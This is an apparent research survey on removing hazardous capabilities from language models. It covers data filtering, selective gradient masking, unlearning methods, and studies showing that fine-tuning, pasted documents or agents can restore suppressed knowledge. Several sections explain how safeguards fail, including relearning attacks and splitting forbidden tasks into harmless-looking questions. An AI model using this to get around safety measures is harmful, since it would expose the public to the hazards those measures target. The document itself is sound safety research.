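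Liu and colleagues' strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. This brought the share down to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen the text. They found no case in which a model had creatively reconstructed a passage. Nearly all of the 40% was therefore leakage in the sense used here.

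The surviving shares were fairly stable across model sizes, which is mildly reassuring, but the number of surviving passages still rose because larger models had memorised more to begin with. The test also provides little evidence about knowledge that doesn't depend on exact wording. A model that can't recite a paragraph may still be able to express its content in other words, and it can learn the same fact from a paraphrase that shares no five-token sequence with the original.

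In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some versions, random tokens replaced about half of the original tokens, in different places each time. No copy contained a long run of the original, yet after fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one text word for word. Cutting the text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens worked much less well.

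Larger models were generally better at these reconstructions, which fits the first expectation. But the researchers needed the full text to make the damaged copies, and a filter would rarely leave hundreds of overlapping copies of one paragraph by accident. The result matters more when someone is trying to get text past a filter.

### Weights set aside for the target

Once the classifier misses a document, ordinary filtering does nothing to stop the model from learning from it. Shilov and colleagues tried to address this with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. The developer switches that part off after training. In one experiment, the reserved part was 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.

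During training, the method treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text that the classifier labels as the target changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently harmless trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole network in the normal way. This includes target text that the classifier missed.

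Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the target, the model predicts target text mostly with those weights, so an unlabelled target document mainly changes them. The method depends on this effect, which Shilov and colleagues found when they measured the gradients.

Researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without labels. After they switched off the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The equivalent figure for ordinary filtering is 100%, because the model learns from all the text the filter misses. With the reserved-weights method, the percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The method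 also made the model's English slightly worse.

Biology was a harder test, because two languages are easy to tell apart. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter deleted biology articles, and the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it retained more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. To guard against the problem with rare words, they adjusted each model's overall word frequencies before measuring its loss.

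The method didn't make the knowledge harder to restore than strict filtering did. The model it produced and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. These numbers are hundreds of times larger than those for document and token filtering in the table above, probably because the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article used in the test, which made it much harder to match.

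Both experiments used tiny models and measured only loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* scales a related method, GRAM, to 5 billion parameters, where it performs about as well as filtering. When only half of the training data had labels, GRAM removed considerably more of the target capability than filtering did. This second comparison is more relevant to a developer who doubts the filter's accuracy.

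### Beyond 5 billion parameters

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scaling study of capability filtering on models near the frontier. The language models in the most recent work, which Glarou and Jaggi described in November, have at most about a billion parameters. Moonshot's comparison involved a model more than 500 times larger than any in the 5-billion-parameter series, but it covered only one model size and only data used after pretraining.

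*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved questions, including how to scale data curation to larger models and datasets and whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering works better as models grow up to a certain size, then worse once models can learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that slip through. They call for studies of models with more than 7 billion parameters. A useful study would apply the same filter at several model sizes and report both the filtered models' scores on practical tasks and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

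*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) includes a forecast for training on the whole web, but it concerns a different kind of filter, the quality filters that developers use to discard spam, repetition and garbled pages. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered web than on any of five filtered versions, if they trained for long enough. From larger samples, the researchers estimate that training without a filter could become the best choice for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations of training compute.

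Capability filters could still work despite that result. A quality filter removes bad writing on every subject, and Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. They didn't delete a subject and test whether the models could still handle it. A model can benefit from badly written pages about cooking and gardening without learning any virology.

When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, small models got worse, but sufficiently large ones improved. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", which may be enough for a large model to learn from. A capability filter that leaves behind lists of ingredients, broken tables or half a page of a manual may therefore leave more for a large model to use than tests on small models suggest. However, the gains took many passes over a great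 deal of scrambled text, so they don't show that a thousand stray fragments would be enough to rebuild a capability. The results also suggest that aggressive filtering may hurt a large, long-trained model more than the small ones on which developers usually test their filters, because the large model may get more out of the harmless text that the filter removes.

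## Relearning after unlearning

Filtering training data works only before training. A developer who finds a problem in a finished model and can't afford to train another may turn to unlearning, which changes the existing model's weights. Researchers have repeatedly restored what unlearning had apparently removed, sometimes by fine-tuning the model on unrelated text. In most cases, the simpler explanation is that the knowledge never left the weights, rather than that the model rebuilt it.

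### Unlearning compared with never learning

An unlearning method normally uses two sets of data. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) count unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact unlearning, which guarantees complete removal but requires far too much computation for large language models, from approximate unlearning, which is only meant to imitate the retrained model's behaviour. Most work on language models uses approximate unlearning.

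A retrained model and an unlearned model can both fail to give the date of an obscure battle, but for different reasons. The retrained model never trained on a document that contained the date, while the unlearned model did, and then went through a short second round of training that changed its answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard than matching behaviour. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the training documents would give that year and the trained weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

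I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that has only learned to reply "I don't know" fails this standard if its weights still contain the correct answer. The standard applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

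### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. On its own it tends to ruin the model, so researchers usually add a term for the retain set, which gives a method called gradient difference:

objective to minimise = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

The number α sets the weight given to the retained material. The first term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 0.1% lowers the objective by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers it by another 2.3, so training keeps changing the model's weights long after the answer has stopped appearing. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *Unlearning That Lasts*, using questions about little-known historical events. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 76% to zero on the forget set and from 60% to zero on the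 retain set. With the retain term, accuracy on the retain set was 47%, but the model often repeated single tokens instead of writing sentences.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique for training models to prefer some answers over others. It treats the answers in the forget set as unwanted:

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives the whole unwanted answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave originally. Unlike the gradient-ascent objective, this loss can't fall below zero, and its pull on the weights weakens as *p* shrinks, at a rate set by β. If β is 0.1, the pull is still 18% of its initial strength after *p* has fallen by a factor of ten billion.

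Representation misdirection works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The best-known version, RMU, has an objective of this form:

objective = |h(forget text) − *cu*|² + α × |h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)|²

Here, h is the activity at one chosen layer, and h₀ is that activity in the original model. The vector *u* is a random direction fixed in advance, and *c* sets its size. Training therefore replaces the normal activity on forget-set text with something close to noise and keeps the activity on other text as it was.

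Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a close variant that adds the random vector to the original activity. Changing weights in just three layers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the score expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. When they replaced the random vector with one associated with writing in French, the share of the model's sentence completions that contained French rose from 22% to 51%. The method evidently redirects the model's activity, which doesn't require erasing anything.

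These objectives depend only on the model's outputs or on its activity at one layer, so none of them measures how much information remains in the weights.

### Testing with facts the fine-tuning data doesn't contain

Suppose a model has learned the randomly chosen birthdays of 1,000 invented people. A developer makes the model unlearn all of them, and its score on four-option questions about them drops to 25%. A researcher then fine-tunes the model on 800 of the birthdays and tests it on the other 200. Because the birthdays are random, the 800 contain no information about the 200. If the score on the 200 rises to 80%, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

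*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a forum post by one of the two researchers behind this test, explains that the fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer. If unlearning taught the model a general habit of not answering birthday questions, fine-tuning that breaks the habit for 800 people is likely to break it for the rest.

With real facts, one forgotten fact may help a model guess another, and fine-tuning may also make the model better at multiple-choice tests. The control for both problems is a model retrained without the forget set and then fine-tuned on the same data. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 25% to 70% and the retrained model's rises from 25% to 35%. About 10 points of the unlearned model's gain then come from what the fine-tuning taught, and the other 35 come from knowledge hidden in its weights. If both models reached 70%, the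 experiment would give no evidence of hidden knowledge.

Many relearning experiments have no control model retrained without the deleted documents, because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. A high score after fine-tuning may then show only that the model can learn that information.

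### Deeb and Roger's split-facts experiment

Deeb and Roger introduced the split-facts test and applied it to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. They had the model unlearn each set, then fine-tuned it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects into broad categories with little in common, fine-tuned on four and tested on a fifth.

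They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and in the main results they kept only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed just by suppressing one format. They reported the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

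For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate is the unlearned model's score divided by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning, which accounts for any improvement in test-taking but doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. For example, if the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. If guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model would still have recovered 81% of the original's margin above guessing.

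Stronger unlearning didn't prevent relearning. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

A fourth set consisted of random birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. This set had a proper control, a model that had never trained on the birthdays. After the same fine-tuning on the other birthdays, the control scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so those other birthdays taught it very little about them.

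On this set, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after each of the other two methods. Since the original model can't have scored above 100%, those two unlearned models must have scored below 35%, hardly better than the model that had never seen the birthdays. The two methods may have removed most of the information about these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse than those of pretraining. They warn that tests based on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

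The researchers also tried to defeat their own test by making a model hide only certain people's birthdays while still answering questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after fine-tuning on some of them, so the test can detect fairly selective hiding. It could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone.

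### Identical answers, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) make the clearest use of a retrained control. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

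When fine-tuned on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle's outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the oracle had trained on addition and subtraction but not on multiplication or division. Every model could learn the missing material from the fine-tuning data, which taught it directly. Only knowledge left over from the original training explains why the bilingual model learned so much faster than two models whose outputs matched its own.

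Siddiqui (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found a similar contrast in image classifiers. After a wide variety of unlearning methods, fine-tuning on retained pictures alone restored accuracy on the forgotten ones, whereas a classifier retrained without those pictures stayed at 50%. The retrained classifier could still reach 50% because classifiers can correctly label many pictures they have never seen, so that part of the ability doesn't depend on having trained on the forgotten pictures.

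### Relearning from loosely related text

Benign relearning is the recovery of unlearned material after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues tested for this in BLUR, a benchmark that covers Harry Potter trivia, hazardous biology and chemistry, and facts about famous people. For each subject they prepared closely related text without the answers, more loosely related text (magic in general for Harry Potter, college biology for the hazardous science, and car brands for the famous people), and "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. The table shows the percentage of the original model's wording that reappeared in the answers.

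| Subject and unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 29 | 49 | 35 | 29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 28 | 49 | 33 | 29 |
| Hazardous science, gradient ascent | 12 | 31 | 17 | 15 |
| Hazardous science, NPO | 8 | 26 | 17 | 15 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 18 | 29 | 27 | 16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 11 | 25 | 26 | 10 |

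Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on how relevant the text is. The pattern is clear for the first two subjects, but for famous people, text about car brands worked about as well as text about films and celebrities.

The measure has a serious weakness because it scores shared wording rather than correctness. On the hazardous science questions, gradient ascent and NPO had left the models writing near-gibberish. Almost any fine-tuning that restores ordinary sentences will also restore some of the original wording, even if it doesn't restore the facts. Singh and colleagues compared this kind of score with human judgments of 360 answers and found that the two agreed poorly.

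Yoon and colleagues found another problem in the differing lengths of the relearning texts. Hu and colleagues measured recovery after one pass through each text, so longer texts changed the model more. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and recorded the highest score during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other texts. Recording the highest of many fluctuating scores inflates the result, but it does so for every text.

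Yoon and colleagues argue that relearning depends on whether the new text has the same form as the forgotten text. They tested this on a model fine-tuned on information about 200 fictitious authors. They made the model unlearn 10 of them and then asked it for their full names. One question identified the author only by a date of birth and a birthplace, Kuwait City. One relearning set contained other questions about the 10 unlearned authors, while the other asked for full names in the same form but about different authors.

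Training on the questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the right authors. In one comparison after gradient ascent, the former restored names within a few steps and the latter restored none, even though the questions about the right authors contained the names the model had to produce, in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". The reversal curse may partly explain this, because these questions gave the name first and asked for the birthplace, whereas the test did the opposite.

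This is hard to explain as rebuilding, because a question about an author born in Taipei gives a model no information about the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, and a response counted only if the full name was exactly right. The simplest explanation is that unlearning had suppressed answers to questions of a certain form, and practice with that form removed the suppression. The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose also fits this explanation. When they reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, benign relearning became much weaker.

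### A method that mostly resisted

The best evidence that unlearning can last comes from Singh and colleagues. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. The loss for both goals is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gradient of this loss is close to zero while the model still gives "No idea" a tiny probability, so training avoids the large early changes that damage models under other methods.

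The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 questions about five topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Iceland and Britain. The scoring is strict, counting a fact as remembered if the model correctly answers any of many different wordings of the question. By this standard, the original model remembered 76% of the facts. The table shows the percentage remembered after unlearning and after further fine-tuning.

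| Method | After unlearning | Fine-tuned on unrelated facts | Fine-tuned on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, twice the training | 1 | 3 | 3 |

They then gave JensUn a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forgotten questions for two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 of the 60 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model also answered 76% of these 60 correctly, or about 46, then 9 is roughly a fifth of its score. In another test, on the 20 Salem questions alone, fine-tuning on 10 brought back one of the other 10.

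These figures are much lower than Deeb and Roger's 88%, and the facts came from pretraining, so the explanation for the random birthdays doesn't apply here. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can expose knowledge hidden by other methods, didn't bring the facts back either. The results show at least that relearning isn't inevitable.

These results don't settle whether the roughly 37 other answers the model once knew are gone. JensUn may have hidden each topic separately, in which case training on two topics would do little to restore the other three. Singh and colleagues reported this harder test only for JensUn, so it's unclear how much models unlearned with other methods would have recovered. Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After an extensive search over training settings, they recovered as much from the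 RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

### When damage looks like forgetting

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) try to distinguish this damage from targeted removal by measuring how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the loss to each weight. They measure this on three kinds of text: the forget set, neighbouring subjects that the model should still know, and general text. A well-targeted method should change the sensitivity far more on the forget set than on the other two.

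Researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter model, with WMDP as the target. Three methods changed almost nothing. Four, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, changed the model's handling of general text about as much as its handling of hazardous text, or more. RMU was the only method that had a larger effect on the forget set than on neighbouring subjects, and the difference was small (7.1% against 6.0%).

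They then ran the same relearning test on 11 of the models. Three of the badly damaged ones regained at most 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Judged by relearning alone, these three would rank among the most secure, but they had also lost most of their ability on neighbouring subjects. The five models that had changed substantially without collapsing regained between 6 and 30 points.

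After fine-tuning, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points, and the one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Judging from the published percentages, the original model scored about 56% and the two methods had lowered that by roughly 27 and 30 points, so fine-tuning restored almost all of the loss. Without a retrained control, some of the recovery could be new learning, but such a complete recovery from a modest amount of training is more typical of hidden knowledge.

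Relearning scores can also overstate how much useful knowledge has returned, partly because fine-tuning may repair general damage from unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post about similar experiments on WMDP, reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with gradient difference also raised its accuracy on MMLU. Part of its apparent relearning was probably a general improvement. When the researchers read the models' answers instead of just scoring their multiple-choice selections, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. The others contradicted themselves or made no sense.

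### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues' third model, which was trained from random weights to copy the oracle, suggests that distillation could be a remedy. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. If the hidden knowledge is in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its outputs, the student cannot copy it.

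Researchers first used three methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled each result into a new model with random weights. The distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. Arithmetic gave similar results, but RMU worked less well there. Before distillation, the RMU model still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division questions it was meant to fail, and its score on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to keep, had dropped to 62%. The best unlearned model scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

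The method needs few labels because the student trains on ordinary, unlabelled pretraining text, including Korean. On Korean passages, it learns to match the unlearned teacher's uninformative predictions instead of predicting the actual next words. A commenter on *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a forum post about the work, argues that this is very similar to filtering, with the teacher acting as the classifier. If so, the student resists relearning for the same reason a filtered model does, which is that it never learned the material.

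Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is zero, the weights don't change, and when α and β are both one, the student starts from random weights. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the model. This agrees with Siddiqui's finding that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helps predict resistance. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

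Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters and targets that are easy to separate from everything else. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered MMLU performance by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the main reason is that they could distil on only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

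### Relearning and recomposition

An unlearned model has already trained on the direct evidence. When its knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning on something else, the most likely source is that earlier training, as Lee and colleagues' comparison shows most clearly. This is more like leakage than recomposition, except that the direct evidence survives in the weights instead of the corpus. A model trained without the documents has no such evidence in its weights, which is why fine-tuning on Wikipedia in *Deep Ignorance* revived suppressed knowledge but did nothing for the filtered models.

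The retrained controls recovered very little, but this is weak evidence against recomposition because the researchers chose, with good reason, material that can't be inferred, such as random birthdays. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't extend to a capability such as coding, because nobody can divide coding into two halves that don't help with each other. These are the skills a model is most likely to assemble from what remains.

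Ataee and Triantafillou use "untraining" to mean removing the influence of particular documents, and "unlearning" to mean removing a whole concept or behaviour. Suppose a chemistry model is retrained without the documents on an industrial process, but works the process out from its textbooks. The untraining is perfect, because those documents have no influence left, but the model still has the capability. A relearning test that used this model as its control would detect no hidden knowledge in an unlearned model that performed equally well.

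For a developer deciding whether to filter training documents, the most useful number in a relearning experiment is the score of the control model retrained without those documents, measured before any fine-tuning. Most unlearning studies of large models lack this score because they don't include a retrained control.

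## Restoring deleted knowledge through the prompt, search tools or reasoning

A user can also restore deleted knowledge without fine-tuning, by pasting the missing material into the prompt. One document may be enough. The model can use the material while it stays in the prompt, but a new conversation starts without it.

The difference is like that between a closed-book exam and an open-book one. A chemistry student who has never studied a process can't describe it from memory, but may be able to follow a written account of it and work out the quantities for a larger batch. Filtering limits what a model can recall, but it has much less effect on what the model can do with a document, because that depends mostly on general skills that the developer wants to keep. The user can supply the document, or an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser) can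 search for it.

### The UnUnlearning argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that in-context learning makes deletion an incomplete way to control what a model can do. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which build on them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer deletes everything about tigers. The model still knows about cats, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who defines a tiger as a big striped cat can therefore ask about tigers and get sensible answers:

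M(*x*) ≈ M′(definition + *x*)

Here M is the original model, M′ is the model after the deletion, and *x* is a question about tigers. Better unlearning methods wouldn't help, because the argument applies even to a model that never trained on any text about tigers. Deleting "striped" as well would help, but it would also make the model worse at answering questions about zebras.

The paper presents this as an argument, with no experiment to show how often it works. The tiger example is also easy, since a single sentence supplies all the missing information. For an industrial process, the equivalent might be a long technical document, and a user who already has that document needs the model less. The argument is stronger when the user can describe only the desired product and the model can work out how to make it, but that requires much more reasoning than applying a definition.

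Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen prompts and answers. They expect screening to be imperfect, partly because whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context. Developers can teach a model that some subjects are off limits, but users can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and can even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. Developers can hardly screen anything on an open-weight model.

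### Open-book tests of filtered models

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* is the simplest case of this argument. The filtered models performed almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a paper's abstract. But O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially from the abstract, so the test mostly measured reading comprehension. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine ten papers into a workable plan, or whether it would make more mistakes than an unfiltered model that has the background knowledge.

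Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did better than filtering here. Models with this safeguard tended to fail the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering resists fine-tuning better, so O'Brien and colleagues combined the two. The combination also held up better when the prompt contained 16 other questions with their answers. But no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book questions, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use both. They therefore recommended filtering as one layer of defence among several.

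A company that keeps its weights private might even benefit from a filtered model's ability to use documents that were left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use research and withholding it from everyone else.

### Why capable agents changed O'Brien's view

*Deep Ignorance* played down the danger of search tools in a footnote, on the grounds that if a model can find hazardous information online, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. In autumn 2026 O'Brien largely abandoned this reasoning. O'Brien wrote that filtering does stop a model from learning a subject, but that it isn't sufficient for open-weight models because attackers can fine-tune them on the subject or supply the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien worried that the paper had made filtering look better than it is.

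The footnote reflected the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly answered questions. It covered only who could find the information, not the work that comes afterwards. A year later O'Brien was using Claude agents around the clock to automate experiments, and found them a tremendous help despite already knowing how to program. Similarly, someone who can find a technical paper may still gain a lot from an agent that reads it, does the calculations and corrects the mistakes. But this is one researcher's experience with software, where an agent can run its own work and see whether it fails. It doesn't measure how much an agent would help in a biology laboratory.

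O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models improve. A robust safeguard would have to prevent an open-weight model from learning the hazardous subject, or from reasoning about it when text on the subject is in the prompt. O'Brien thinks building one requires new science and scaling up known techniques won't be enough.

A more general objection to filtering is related to Wei's point about models that look things up. A developer who could stop a model from misusing what it finds online could presumably use the same safeguard for what it remembers, making filtering unnecessary. This objection is weaker for open-weight developers, because an attacker who removes a filtered model's other safeguards still has to find the missing material.

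### Learning to program from examples in the prompt

A document can supply missing facts, but it is harder to test whether examples in a prompt can supply a missing skill, because nearly every modern corpus contains some direct evidence for the skills people want to test. Historical language models, trained only on text from before a certain date, avoid much of this problem. *talkie*, the largest such model its developers knew of in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers to program.

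In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models of this kind could learn Python from a few sample functions in the prompt. They compared historical models of several sizes with "modern twins" that had the same architecture but were trained on web text. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct. This scoring is generous because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time.

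The historical models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But with 100 attempts, a model could also find a one-character change by trying small variations, so the result is only weak evidence of a rebuilt skill.

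Fine-tuning made a larger difference. The model card *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of *talkie* fine-tuned on 100,000 records of agents working on software problems. On a test of 446 real programming problems, it solved an average of 20, or 4.48%. According to *talkie-web-coder*, the modern twin solved about 26, or 5.75%, after similar fine-tuning. Chance is zero, so the historical model's score was 78% of its twin's, and the gap could be variation between runs. Both scores are very low, so it is hard to tell how the two would compare if they were better programmers. Still, most of what either model could do on this test evidently came from the fine-tuning data.

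### Later text in historical corpora

Text written after a cutoff date gets through date filters, even though such a filter looks easy to apply because nobody has to decide what a document is about. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of *talkie* could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and describe his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

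In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced some of the later knowledge that leaked into their model, TypewriterLM, to the dates in library catalogues. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so a filter that uses these dates keeps volumes published after the cutoff if the journal was founded before it. The model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from two such volumes. Old books can also carry modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Modern AI models used to transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, and fine-tuning on a modern model's answers brings in later language and ideas.

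Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table gives the percentage of events before and after each model's cutoff for which the answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. The last column divides the after-cutoff percentage by the before-cutoff percentage.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events | Later events | Ratio |
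|---|---|---|---|---|
| *talkie* | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

When an answer also had to give the right year, almost none of the later events counted as recalled. But these low figures don't prove that the corpora contain no later text, because the models also failed to recall many events that their training data should have covered. The standard version of GPT-1900, for example, trained on some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

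Leakage doesn't undermine the main result of the programming test. A few stray pages of code in the training data would have raised the historical models' scores, so they can't explain why those scores were so low.

### Reinventing algorithms after unlearning

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reinvent an idea, using unlearning instead of retraining. They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each one, they trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing it. They then set programming problems that required an equally fast algorithm. The models could run code and got feedback after each failure. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts when the models were given no hint, the general idea,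 or a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language.

| Model | No hint | General idea | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. One of the nine, Moore's voting algorithm, finds the majority item in a list by cancelling out pairs of different items. It takes only a few lines of code, yet all 384 attempts without hints failed. With the step-by-step explanation, Gemma succeeded 87.5% of the time, so it could write the program once it knew the method.

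The successes are poor evidence that the models reinvented the algorithms, because unlearning often leaves knowledge in the weights. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues skipped the unlearning and only prevented models from writing an algorithm's name. The average success rate fell by 23 points, which suggests how much these models normally rely on memory.

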